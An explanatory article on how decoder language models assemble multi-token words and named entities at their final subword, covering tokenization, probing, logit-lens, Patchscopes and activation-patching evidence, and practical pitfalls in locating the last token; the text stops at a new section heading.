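# Reading multi-token words and named entities at their final subword token

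## Subword tokens and the vector a probe reads

Large language models process text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model keeps one vector of numbers for each token position, so a word of four tokens has four vectors, and none is reserved for the word as a whole. Researchers who want to know whether a model represents some property of a word or name, such as the grammatical case of a noun or the profession of a singer, must therefore choose which vector to examine. In models that generate text from left to right, they usually choose the one at the word's final token. One step in the argument for that choice follows from how such models work, but the rest can only be settled by experiments.

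### How a tokenizer divides words

A tokenizer turns text into tokens. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) describes byte-pair encoding as the most widely used method. It starts from single characters or bytes and counts which neighbouring pair occurs most often in a large sample of text. It merges that pair into a new vocabulary entry, counts again, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a planned size. The tokenizer then applies the same merges to new text, in the order they were learned, so frequent words become single tokens while rare words are split into several. Researchers call all these tokens subwords, even those that are complete words.

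Tokenizers split words based on frequency alone, and the cuts can fall in odd places. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern". The tokenizer of Meta's Llama-2-7b, which has a vocabulary of about 32,000 entries, cuts it into four pieces: "␣n", "ort", "he" and "astern", where ␣ stands for the space before the word. Neither "north" nor "east" stays whole. Capitalization also affects the cuts. "Hawaii" becomes two pieces, "␣Hawai" and "i", while "hawaii" becomes four, "␣ha", "w", "ai" and "i".

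Both spellings end in the same token, "i". Each vocabulary entry has one starting vector, so this "i" starts with the same vector as the "i" at the end of any other word the tokenizer splits there. If a probe later detects information about Pacific islands at that position, that information must have come from other positions or from the model's weights.

A preceding space can also change how a word is split. In *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, Land and Meister (2026) give the example of "together", which may be one token after a space but two, "to" and "gether", without one. In cl100k, OpenAI's vocabulary for GPT-4, they counted 5,178 words that are one token in one form and two or more in the other.

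### Layers and attention

The model looks up the starting vector of each token and passes the whole row of vectors through a stack of layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a typical case, a model on the Llama pattern with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The hidden state is the vector at one position after a given layer. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and both add their output to what is already there:

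h(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ−1) + a(t, ℓ) + m(t, ℓ)

Here t is the token position, ℓ is the layer, a is the attention output and m is the feed-forward output. Because each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, researchers often speak of a "residual stream" that runs through the layers at each position.

Attention moves information between positions. At position t, it computes a weight for every position it may draw on, then adds a weighted sum of vectors derived from those positions. The feed-forward part is a small two-layer network that processes each position separately, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) sets out. So the piece "ort" can affect the vector at "astern" only through attention, though the feed-forward part can then process the information attention has moved there.

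Decoder models such as GPT and Llama use causal attention, in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. They need this restriction because they learn by predicting the next token at every position, and access to later tokens would reveal the answer. Encoder models such as BERT learn by filling in hidden words and use bidirectional attention, in which each position draws on the text on both sides.

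When "northeastern" is split into "␣n", "ort", "he" and "astern", a decoder's hidden state at "he" can depend only on those first three pieces and whatever came before the word. Adding layers does not change this, because no position that "he" attends to can depend on "astern" either. In an encoder given the same pieces, even the state at "␣n" can depend on "astern" from the first layer, so the choice between first, last and averaged subwords is a separate question for encoders.

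### Probes and activation patching

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train to predict a property from a hidden state, while the language model itself stays fixed. Most probes are linear. For a yes-or-no property, *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) gives the usual form, a logistic regression:

P(y = 1 | x) = σ(xW)

The vector x comes from the model, and W holds one learned weight for each dimension of x. The function σ turns the weighted sum into a value between 0 and 1. To test for the property "is a city", a researcher would run many sentences through the model, save the hidden state at one layer and one position in each, fit W on some of the sentences, and measure accuracy on the others.

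A probe can also have many outputs. Feucht and colleagues trained theirs to score every entry in the vocabulary in order to recover the token at a position or one of its neighbours. They fitted a separate probe for each layer and each offset, from three tokens back to one token ahead, on a sample of 428,000 tokens.

High probe accuracy means the property can be recovered from the vector, but the model may not use it. Activation patching tests for use by changing the vector and measuring the effect on the output. A teaching page from Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, explains a version of the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of". An ordinary run gives "Seattle". A second run adds noise to the tokens' starting vectors, which is meant to spoil the answer. A third run repeats the noise but restores one hidden state, or the output of one component,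 from the ordinary run. If "Seattle" returns, that one vector contained enough of the lost information to recover the answer. Repeating this for every layer and position maps where the information had an effect.

### Four premises for the last subword

Suppose a word or name fills the token positions p to q in a decoder. The case for placing the probe at q needs four premises:

1. Only position q and the positions after it have received every piece of the word.
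2. The model combines the pieces at q.
3. The combined result is still readable at the layer where the probe is placed.
4. The attribute belongs to the whole word or name.

Premise 1 follows from causal attention and needs no experiment. Researchers routinely rely on it. For example, *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) leaves the tokens before an entity out of its probing results, on the grounds that they cannot contain anything about it. The premise rules out the positions before q for anything that depends on the final piece, but it does not favour q over later positions, such as the comma or verb that comes next. If access to information were all that mattered, the best choice would be the final position of the entire prompt, which can draw on everything before it.

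The other three premises are empirical, and any of them could fail for a given model, word or attribute.

Kaplan et al. and Feucht et al. both report evidence that much of the combining of subwords in Llama models happens at the last subword, though Kaplan et al. could not recover every word there. A decoder could instead leave the pieces at their own positions, without combining them at q, and use attention to gather them when a later prediction needs them.

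There is also a reason to expect some difficulty. When the model processes the last subword, it often has no way to tell that the word is over. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, work through the sentence opening "She saw the mark". Tokenizers of the GPT type mark where words begin, by attaching the space to the first piece, and leave the ends unmarked. After "␣mark" the next token may be "er", and then the word was "marker" all along. Only the token after the word settles the matter. Pimentel and Meister derive what this does to the probability of the word:

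p(mark | She saw the) = p(␣mark | She saw the) × B(She saw the mark) / B(She saw the)

B is the probability, after the given text, that the next token begins a new word or that the text ends. The B in the numerator is therefore the model's estimate of the probability that "mark" is complete. Without the correction, the probability of "mark" also includes the probability of "marker", and *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that the probabilities of all possible words can then add up to more than one. This matters for a probe because any combining at q has to happen before the next token confirms that the word ends there.

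That uncertainty comes from a design choice. *Lost in Space Marking* (2022) compares tokenizers that mark the first piece of a word with tokenizers that mark the last, and finds no consensus among developers and no theory behind their choices. Land and Meister's scheme marks both sides of every word, so the final piece of "mark" would differ from the same letters inside "marker". In a decoder with such a vocabulary, the token at q would show that the word ends there.

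Premise 3 concerns depth. The model also uses the vector at q to predict the next token, and in later layers more and more of the vector may encode that prediction. A word that a probe can read in the middle layers may therefore be hard to read near the top, so a failed probe at a single layer is weak evidence that the model never formed the word.

As for premise 4, some attributes are contained in a single piece. If a tokenizer cuts "cats" into "ca" and "ts", the plural ending is already in the last piece before the first layer. A probe for number could then succeed at q without the model combining any pieces. The simplest check is to train the same probe on the starting vectors, before the first layer. If it does just as well there, the piece alone was enough. Whether a word begins with a capital is a property of its first piece, and the tone of a sentence belongs to no single word, so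 there is no special reason to read either attribute at the last subword.

### When a prefix is enough

A model can sometimes identify a name before its end. Premise 1 doesn't rule this out, because it is about which pieces a position has received. Feucht and colleagues explain the usual situation with "Space Needle". At "Space", the model cannot yet add information about Seattle, since the name might turn out to be "Space Jam" or "Space Station". They add that this is not a firm rule, since after "The", "E" and "iff", a model may already have enough to identify the Eiffel Tower, without "el" or "Tower". How early this happens depends on how common the name is and on the context.

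A patching experiment in *recall and regurgitation in gpt2*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, also supports this. Given the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", the model gave "Paris" a probability of about 0.93. Adding noise to the tokens of "Eiffel" cut this to about 0.1. Restoring a hidden state from the clean run helped most at two places, including the last token of "Eiffel" around layers ten to twenty. That position comes before "tower", so the model had useful information about the landmark before the name was complete. The experiment used one prompt about one very famous building, and the noise left "tower" intact, so later positions could still draw on that word. It still shows that the last token of a full name need not be the first place where the entity's identity has an effect. For an obscure name that shares its opening with many others,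 a prefix should be much less informative.

### Locating the last subword in text

Researchers usually mark words and names by character positions, while the model works with token positions, so an exact definition of the last subword has to connect the two. If characters are numbered from 0 and a word or name starts at character s and ends just before character e, its last subword is the token that contains its final character, e−1. Byte-level vocabularies can split one character across several tokens, in which case the last subword is the last of those tokens.

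The text "northeastern Hawaii" is a convenient test because the Llama-2 splits above cover all of it. Its 19 characters are indexed from 0 to 18.

| Token index | Token | Characters covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ␣n | 0 |
| 1 | ort | 1–3 |
| 2 | he | 4–5 |
| 3 | astern | 6–11 |
| 4 | ␣Hawai | 12–17 |
| 5 | i | 18 |

Llama-2's tokenizer adds a space before the first word, but that space doesn't count as a character of the text. "Hawaii" occupies characters 13 through 18. Character 18 is in token 5, so the probe reads the hidden state at "i". "Northeastern" ends at character 11, which is in token 3. In lower case, "hawaii" splits into two more tokens, so its last subword moves from index 5 to index 7, though that token is still "i". If the model puts a special start token before the text, as Llama-2 normally does, every token index goes up by one and "Hawaii" ends at index 6.

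The leading space causes the most common mistakes. Token 4 begins at character 12, one character before the name does, so a program that accepts only tokens lying wholly inside the name would discard it. That does no harm here, but if a name were a single token, the program would find nothing. A stray space at the end is worse. If an annotator marks "northeastern " with the space after it, the final character becomes number 12, and the rule returns "␣Hawai", a piece of the next word. It is also unsafe to tokenize a word on its own and count the pieces. "Together" may have two pieces alone but one in the middle of a sentence, and a program that counts two will read the vector of the token after it.

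The last subword of a possessive name depends on what the researcher counts as the unit. In "Hawaii's coast" the name is "Hawaii", and its last subword is the "i" before the apostrophe. Pimentel and Meister point out that one may equally define words by the white space around them. "Hawaii's" is then one word, and its last subword belongs to the ending. Tokenizers also differ in how they treat the ending. Before any merging, a tokenizer cuts the text into chunks by a fixed pattern, and no token can cross from one chunk to the next. Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1*, the documentation of a third-party version of OpenAI's tokenizer, lists these patterns. The ones for GPT-4 and Llama 3 make "'s" a separate chunk, while the one for GPT-4o leaves it attached to the word, so a token could in principle hold the end of a name together with the apostrophe. A copy of OpenAI's own file on Glama has the same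 rules for GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Punctuation after a name also affects which token counts as its last. Feucht and colleagues split their Wikipedia text into words at white space, a method they call naive. By that rule "Seattle," is one word, and its last token is the comma. A probe at the comma reads a position after the name, and if the attribute is the city's location, this is a different experiment from probing the last token of the name itself. Defining the word by its characters avoids this as long as the marked span ends at the final "e".

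Punctuation in front of a name is more likely to end up inside one of its tokens. The GPT-4 pattern lets a single bracket or quotation mark join the letters after it, so "(Seattle" may begin with a token that contains the bracket. The older GPT-2 pattern lets only a space join the letters. If a text opens with 'Seattle' in single quotes, the GPT-4 pattern's rule for contractions matches the quotation mark and the "S", leaving "eattle" behind. The last subword still contains the right final letter, but the pieces before it differ from those the name has elsewhere.

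A name inside a longer name can end at the same token as the longer one. In "University of Washington", the names of the state and the university both end at "Washington", so the definition gives them the same vector. A probe for the attributes of either reads that vector, so each example must be labeled as the state or the university. When the shorter name ends earlier, as "New York" does in "New York Times", a decoder reaches its last token before receiving anything that distinguishes the newspaper from the city. Marking only the longest name in each place avoids both problems but loses some examples.

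A surname used alone is easy to locate but harder to interpret. In a text that introduces Neil Young and later says only "Young", the later mention may well be a single token, with no subwords to combine. To represent the musician at the mention's final subword, the model has to connect the surname with the earlier full name, so premise 2 becomes a claim about reference. If "Young" comes first and "Neil" appears only later, causal attention keeps the later word from affecting the vector at "Young", and the probe can read only what the model infers from the surname and the preceding words.

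The definition fits least well when a token runs past the end of the unit, as one that joined the end of a name to "'s" would. Pimentel and Meister note that some tokenizers can even have entries that span several words, though SentencePiece, a common tokenizer library, disables this by default. The token containing the name's final character is still the best choice available, because the model has not yet read that character at the token before it. But its starting vector already includes material from outside the name. A careful researcher would flag these cases and check whether the result holds without them.

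## When a whole word can be read at its last subword

Probing the last subword assumes, among other things, that the model combines a word's pieces there and that the combined word is still readable at the probed layer. Kaplan and colleagues tested both assumptions, mainly on Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. They used a nearest-neighbour probe, made a comparison with the model's vocabulary, and prompted the model to repeat the word. "Readable" means something different for each method, which affects how much we can conclude from a success or a failure.

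### Telling words from nonwords

The simplest of these tests checks only whether hidden states at the last subword differ between real words and meaningless strings. Kaplan and colleagues drew 10,000 English words from the Gutenberg corpus, of which 53% had two tokens, 37.3% had three and the rest had four. They made nonwords such as "quadruropic" and "nonwith" by shuffling these tokens, but kept each token in a position where it occurs in real words. The "ing" of "directing", for example, still ends a nonword.

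For each layer they built a k-nearest-neighbour probe, which stores the hidden states of 80% of the items and labels each remaining item by a vote among the four closest stored states. Half the items were real words, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was close to that in the first few layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, peaked at 89% at layer 13 and fell slightly after layer 20. The low accuracy in the first few layers means the last subword alone doesn't reveal whether an item is a real word.

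The model might still only register that certain tokens often follow one another, without combining them into a word. To check this, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last token of words with three or more tokens. Llama 2 splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", so the probe reads the state at "h". The opening tokens of a real word also often occur together, but accuracy reached only 61%.

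This rules out the idea that any familiar run of pieces, complete or not, is enough for high accuracy. It doesn't rule out co-occurrence in general, because the penultimate position has received one piece fewer and so has less co-occurrence information. Causal attention also guarantees part of the gap, since whether "un", "h" and a third piece make a word depends on the third piece, which the penultimate position can't access. A stricter control would use non-word sequences that are as frequent as the real words, such as common fragments that run across a word boundary.

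The probe tended to reject rare words such as "Unitarianism" and accept nonwords that resemble real ones, errors that could also come from a detector of frequent sequences. A second set of nonwords, which linguists had designed to look plausible to people, was even easier to separate from real words, so the shuffled strings were at least not unusually easy. However, the probe's yes-or-no label doesn't identify which word the vector represents.

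### The logit lens and artificially split words

To recover the identity of a word, Kaplan and colleagues adapted the logit lens, a method that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The usual version compares a hidden state from any layer with the model's output vectors, one for each vocabulary entry, and returns the entry that matches best. Researchers normally use it to see which next token the model favours partway through its layers. Kaplan et al. wanted the current word, so they compared the hidden state with the starting vectors (the input embeddings) instead:

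ŵ(ℓ) = argmax over v of e(v) · h(q, ℓ)

Here e(v) is the starting vector of vocabulary entry v, and q is again the last subword. Retrieval succeeds if ŵ is the original word. Cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, gave nearly identical curves.

The lens can only return words that have their own vocabulary entry, so the test needs words that are normally one token. Kaplan and colleagues took such words from Wikipedia text and split them at random into two to five pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". Each split word followed the 100 tokens that came before it in the original text. The retrieval rate began to rise after layer 4, was high from layer 8, and peaked at over 80% at layer 15 before declining. For 93.2% of the words, the lens returned the whole word at one or more layers. The vocabulary is too large for lucky guesses to explain this, and the context can't explain much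 of it either, because the rates were only slightly lower without it.

By the middle layers, the hidden state at "ts" is closer to "cats" than to any other entry. For these words, this is good evidence that the pieces combine at the last subword. These are favourable cases, though, because the model already has a vector for "cats", learned when the word appeared as a single token throughout training.

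Typos make the task harder because the pieces no longer spell the target word, so joining them correctly is not enough. Kaplan and colleagues swapped two adjacent letters, deleted a letter or inserted one, which usually breaks a single-token word into several. For example, "develpoment" becomes "de", "vel", "p" and "oment". The lens recovered the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases at the best layer, and in 66% at one or more layers. Surrounding text may help the model correct the typo. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) reports neurons in early and late layers that fix typos using nearby text, and others in the middle layers that use the wider context.

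### Patchscopes and words that are always split

A word that the tokenizer always splits has no starting vector of its own, so this lens cannot return it. For these words, Kaplan and colleagues used the method from *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024). This method takes a hidden state from one run of a model and inserts it into a second run, whose output shows what the vector contains. The experimenter chooses the prompt, position, model and layer for each run. The logit lens fits the same framework.

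Kaplan et al. used the same model for both runs. They took the hidden state at the last subword after layer ℓ and put it in place of the starting vector at X in this prompt:

Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)

An attempt counted as a success only if the model generated every token of the word. For "unhappiness", the model had to generate "un", "h" and "appiness" from the single vector taken from "appiness".

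Retrieval rose steeply around layers 3 and 4, reached 64% with vectors from layers 5 to 7, and then fell. The model repeated 77.4% of the words correctly from at least one layer. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B showed a similar rise and fall, and Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B did better than Llama2-7B on these words.

A success here is impressive because the model writes out the whole word from one vector, although nobody trained a probe to find the word and the model never received such a vector as input during training. The vector may just hold a list of separate pieces, which the second run then copies out. Feucht and colleagues' work on token erasure is evidence against this, since a linear probe at the last subword gets worse at recovering the earlier pieces over the early layers. But the second run is not linear, so it could still recover pieces that a linear probe misses.

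### Tests on newer models

Two papers from 2026 apply these instruments to later models. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, cut whole questions into single characters and used the lens with input embeddings. They scored each layer by

R(ℓ) = |T ∩ P(ℓ)| / |T|

T is the set of tokens that the tokenizer would normally produce for the question. P(ℓ) contains every vocabulary entry that ranks among the five best matches at any character position. Kaplan et al. used a stricter criterion, which allowed one guess at one position.

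Across four question-answering benchmarks, the score at the best layer was about 96% for Gemma-2-9B, 51–55% for Qwen2.5-7B and 56–71% for Llama-3.2-3B. When Yang and colleagues accepted only matches within the word's own characters, the scores fell slightly and the pattern stayed the same. A match could still occur at any character of the word, so the experiment confirms that models rebuild words from fragments but does not show that they do so at the last fragment. Splitting words at random into larger pieces gave similar curves.

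They also tested whether the model uses the recovered words. In every layer from a chosen one to the top, they took the hidden states at each word's characters and removed the part that points along that word's output vector. Accuracy on the questions dropped substantially when the removal began in an early layer and hardly at all when it began in a late one.

Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, applied Patchscopes to Qwen3-30B-A3B, several Qwen3.5 models and TinyAya, a small multilingual model, in fourteen languages. They decoded the states at earlier pieces as well as the last one, and found that prefixes tend to become readable before the whole word. For example, the tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". "Lay" is readable at "ay" after the first layer, and "Layla" is readable at "la" after the fifth. The penultimate position can therefore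 hold a combined unit, which is a reason to interpret the 61% in the nonword test cautiously. That figure measures how well the probe separates incomplete words from nonwords, and a model could combine "L" and "ay" without making that separation easy.

All of these models have public weights. The methods need access to hidden states, so outside researchers cannot run them on closed commercial models.

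### What a failed decoding shows

Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the 22.6% of words they never decoded may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon", their name for the set of words it can represent as wholes. This is probably true of some of them. In a later experiment with a different repetition prompt, they decoded 72.9% of the multi-token words they tried from Wikipedia, 58.3% from biomedical abstracts and only 16.0% from Arabic Wikipedia. We would expect this kind of decline if models form whole-word vectors mainly for words that are common in their training data. But a decoding can also fail for at least three other reasons.

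Whether a word can be read at its last subword depends partly on how it is split. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) gave models the same word as a single token and as two artificial pieces. They measured the cosine similarity between the two resulting hidden states near the top of the network (layer 30 in Llama2-7B, counting from zero), which they call canonicity. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama2-7B predicted nearly the same next tokens as for the whole word. When it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had begun "draft" or "diet". The model failed to assemble "advanced" from this second split even though it has a representation of the word.

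Such failures change what the model goes on to write. The most likely next token was the same as for the whole word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, against 24% in the lowest fifth. Busigin and Pinter could also predict the failures as early as layer 2, by fitting a single direction to the hidden states. For words without context, this direction ranked a successful split above a failed one 94% of the time, using only the top and bottom fifths. They could not test words that are always split, because these have no single-token version to compare with, so a bad split of such a word is hard to distinguish from a word the model doesn't know.

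Alternatively, the vector may contain the word in a form the lens cannot read. Busigin and Pinter paired words that share a last piece, such as "poor" split as "po" and "or" and "error" split as "err" and "or". The model assembled the first word in each pair well and the second badly. The researchers copied the hidden state at the shared piece from the first word's run into the second's and let the second run finish. Across many such pairs in Llama2-7B, copying the state after layer 2 closed 80% of the gap to the word in the first run. The input-embedding lens reads split words well only from layer 8. In the layers between, the vector can already determine which word the later layers produce, although it does not yet resemble that word's starting vector. So if the lens finds no word at layer 4, that is poor evidence that the pieces are still separate.

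The lens recovered only about half of Qwen2.5-7B's tokens, and just 39% of those with five or more characters, but splitting the questions into characters lowered the model's accuracy by only 2 to 9 percentage points. Llama-3.2-3B had higher recovery scores and lost 31 to 36 points. The tokens the lens missed in Qwen are ordinary English words that the model has as single vocabulary entries and can still answer questions about, so it probably either represents them in a way that the lens doesn't detect or relies on fewer of them. Within a model family, however, Yang and colleagues found that stronger recovery in the early layers went with smaller losses, so the score seems more useful for comparing sizes of one model than for comparing different models.

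The model that does the reading can also fail, particularly with Patchscopes. Mehta and colleagues added the units they had decoded to the vocabularies of four Qwen3.5 models and measured how many tokens this saved. The savings grew with model size except at 4 billion parameters. They suspect that the 4B model tends to answer the repetition prompt with "thinking" text, which would hide a word that the vector contains. This explanation is plausible but untested. A model may also repeat common words easily but misspell long ones.

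Before concluding that a model lacks a word, a researcher should try other layers and prompts, and check whether the model can define the word or use it correctly. If it can, a failed decoding at the last subword shows at most that the word is not readable there.

### Why readability falls and which layer to probe

The tests on Llama2-7B produced the following results.

| Test | Where accuracy rises | Best result at one layer | Correct at one layer or more |
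|---|---|---|---|
| Words against nonwords, nearest neighbours | Layers 2–6 | 89%, layer 13 | – |
| Artificially split words, input-embedding lens | After layer 4 | Over 80%, layer 15 | 93.2% |
| Words with typos, input-embedding lens | After layer 4 | About 40%, around layer 15 | 66% |
| Words that are always split, Patchscopes | Layers 3–4 | 64%, layers 5–7 | 77.4% |

All four curves fall again in later layers. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the prediction of the next token may be replacing the word in the vector, and the canonicity results fit this. In the best fifth of splits, the split word and the whole word have an average similarity of 0.97 at layer 30, long after the layer where the lens starts to read the word less often. So the two versions remain alike while both move away from the word's starting vector. They may be alike at that depth because they lead to the same prediction,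 and Busigin and Pinter found that this similarity tracks next-token predictions best in the late layers.

The lens compares every layer with the same fixed set of starting vectors, so its score falls whenever the hidden state drifts away from them, even if the word is still in the vector. The nearest-neighbour probe uses examples from the same layer, and its accuracy dropped only slightly after layer 20. The two tests measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a probe trained on a late layer could still recover much of what the lens misses.

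The fall isn't universal either. In the character-level experiments, recovery in Gemma-2-9B rose early and stayed high through the top layers, while in Llama-3.2-3B it started at about a quarter of the tokens and jumped in the middle to late layers. Neither result shows that the current word is best read in late layers. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors for input and output, so near the top this lens can't be used to distinguish the word just read from the one the model is about to predict. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the words that became readable late had little effect on the answers.

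For Llama2-7B, a search for the best layer should focus on layers 5 to 20. The exact peaks are less reliable because Kaplan and colleagues report them inconsistently. They give the lens peak for split words as layer 15 in the text but layers 16–17 in a figure caption, and the Patchscopes peak as layer 7 in one place and layer 5 in another. The gap between the two peaks is also hard to interpret, because the Patchscopes test used naturally split words and the lens test used artificially split ones. The natural splits appeared throughout Llama 2's training and the artificial ones rarely if ever did, which may be why the natural ones became readable in earlier layers.

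It is better to train a probe at every layer, or every few layers, than to rely on the layer where a lens works best. A trained probe learns weights for its own layer and does not need the vector to resemble anything in the vocabulary. The layer should be chosen on one set of held-out words and the accuracy reported on another, since picking the best of 32 scores on the test words would inflate the accuracy. No single layer will suit every word. With Patchscopes, the best layers gave 64%, against 77.4% across all layers, so at least 13% of the words were readable only at other layers.

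## How attention and feed-forward layers assemble the word

Attention moves information from a word's earlier subwords to its last one, where the feed-forward layers can then process it. Most researchers accept this outline but disagree about how the second step works, and estimates of when it finishes vary by method.

### Early evidence for detokenization

Detokenization is the usual name for how a model joins subwords internally. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to 2022 and the discovery of neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". A neuron here is one unit in the inner layer of the feed-forward network.

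Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched for such neurons in Pythia, a family of open models. They chose 21 two-word compounds, such as "social security", that mean something different from their separate words, and looked for neurons that fire on the pair but not on either word in other contexts. Many neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also fired on many unrelated phrases. The summed activations of three neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination the researchers observed. So a phrase may have no dedicated neuron in the early layers but still activate a distinctive combination of shared ones. Phrases can share neurons this way because only one two-token sequence can end at a given token.

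Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, removed or swapped whole layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Changing the middle layers did little harm to the models' predictions, but removing the first layer ruined them. Early layers also gave more of their attention to the five preceding tokens than later layers did. Lad and colleagues proposed detokenization as the first of four processing stages with fuzzy boundaries. The removal result is weak evidence for that stage, because they interpret the first layer as an extension of the starting vectors, and a model could break without it for reasons unrelated to joining tokens into words.

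### Attention first, then feed-forward updates

Kaplan and colleagues studied more directly how subwords are joined. They took 5,571 words that Llama2-7B's tokenizer splits in two, ran each in its Wikipedia context, and measured the attention weight from the second subword to the first. The weight was high in the first two or three layers and then fell by up to about 90%.

Single-token words also attend to the token before them in early layers, so the comparison with them matters more than the raw weights. In layers 1 and 2, counting from zero, second pieces attended to the preceding token significantly more than single-token words did. In layer 0 and in layers 3 to 17, they attended to it less. Words of three and four tokens showed the same early peak. This timing is consistent with the model briefly gathering information from a word's earlier pieces, although attention weights show only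 which positions the model draws from, not how it uses the information.

To test the second step, they applied the logit lens to the feed-forward output alone, instead of the whole hidden state, using misspelled words. For about 70% of these words, the output matched the correctly spelled word in at least one layer, and the match appeared a few layers earlier than in the hidden state. We would expect this order if the feed-forward part adds the word to the hidden state.

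They then split the ending off single-token words ending in "ing", "ion" or "est", so that "eating" became "eat" and "ing". At each ending, they set to zero the feed-forward outputs that the lens decoded as the whole word. This affected only about 5% of the layers, or one or two out of 32. Retrieval fell from 85% to 18%, while zeroing the same number of randomly chosen outputs had little or no effect.

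This test is somewhat circular because it uses the same lens to select the outputs and to measure the damage from removing them. Removing the vectors that point most clearly towards "eating" is bound to make the hidden state point less towards "eating".

A second test avoids the problem by scoring the model's answers. Kaplan and colleagues asked for the capitals of countries whose names are normally one token. The model got 95% right with the names intact and 88% with the names split in two. Zeroing random outputs lowered this to 74%, and zeroing the outputs that carried the country's name lowered it to 41%. The 33-point difference between the last two figures is the best estimate of how much losing the name lowers accuracy. It may be too high, because the random outputs could come from any layer. If the outputs that carried the name cluster in layers where the model also recalls facts about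 the country, removing any output there might lower accuracy unusually far. Zeroing random outputs from those same layers would settle whether this happens.

### The two splits of "advanced"

Busigin and Pinter set out to separate the two steps within the same words. Their measure of success is canonicity, which for Llama2-7B is

C = cos(h_split(q, 30), h_whole(30))

The first vector comes from the last piece of the split word and the second from the single-token version. The comparison of next-token predictions uses KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

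When "advanced" is split as "ad + vanced", the model predicts continuations such as "technology", and its predictions diverge from those for the whole word by only 0.05. The average divergence was 0.09 in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and 1.86 in the lowest fifth. When the split is "advance + d", the model oddly treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Llama 2's tokenizer normally attaches a space to a piece that begins a word, so the lack of a space on this "d" should have ruled out a new word.

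Other words show how much can depend on moving the cut by a letter or two.

| Word | Good split | Canonicity | Bad split | Canonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | sh + own | 0.96 | show + n | 0.29 |
| median | med + ian | 0.92 | media + n | 0.26 |
| gender | g + ender | 0.98 | ge + nder | 0.36 |
| cried | c + ried | 0.92 | cr + ied | 0.29 |

Busigin and Pinter picked these examples from the words with the largest gaps, so they are extreme cases. Spelling alone doesn't show which splits will work. In "advance + d", "show + n" and "media + n", the first piece is a familiar word and the last is a single letter that could belong to almost any word, but neither is true of "ge + nder" or "cr + ied".

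### Matched pairs

To find out which component accounts for the difference between successful and failed splits, Busigin and Pinter built pairs of two-piece words with one of each. In 6,409 pairs, the words share their last piece, like "po + or" (canonicity 0.91) and "err + or" (0.48). In another 6,254, they share their first piece, like "fo + lder" (0.94) and "fo + od" (0.51).

If two runs share the last piece, they start with the same vector at that position, so any difference there must arrive through attention. If they share the first piece instead, attention can collect the same information from it in both runs, so the difference must come from how the model handles the last piece.

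They then used activation patching. They copied the output of one component at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one, let the failed run finish, and checked how close it came to the successful run's word:

gap closed = (C_patched − C_failed) / (C_successful − C_failed)

All three values are similarities to the successful word, so for the pair above they measure how far the "error" run has moved towards "poor".

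When the last piece was shared, copying the attention output of layer 1 raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69, closing 53% of the gap to the successful split's 0.91. This was the largest effect of any single component. Nothing in layer 0 had an effect, and later attention layers added little. This agrees well with the attention weights that Kaplan and colleagues measured, which began to favour split words at the same layer.

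Attention also carries information between words, so Busigin and Pinter tested whether the effect was specific to joining the pieces of a word. They repeated the test on ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", using a version of the score that works for both cases. Copying layer 1 attention output closed 6.2% of the gap for these pairs and 50.8% for split words. In failed splits, the model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction for the whole word 3.5% of the time before the patch and 27.6% after it. When the patch used attention output from an unrelated word, the match rate was only 3.9%.

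With a shared first piece, the result reversed. Copying the layer 1 attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the layer 1 feed-forward output closed 53%. The 1% figure makes sense because the two attention outputs were already nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95.

The feed-forward figure is harder to interpret because the output copied from "folder" includes what the feed-forward part computes from "lder" alone, as well as anything it computes from "fo" and "lder" together. Output from an unrelated word closed 12% of the gap, which rules out a general boost. A better control would copy the output from another word that ends in "lder". If that closed almost as much of the gap, the output would mainly identify the last piece, and later layers would combine the pieces.

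In pairs with the same last piece, copying the feed-forward output of layer 2 closed 28% of the gap. Since the last pieces were identical, the useful part of that output had to depend on the first piece. So the feed-forward part processes information from both pieces. It is less certain that most of the joining happens in layer 1.

### What attention passes on

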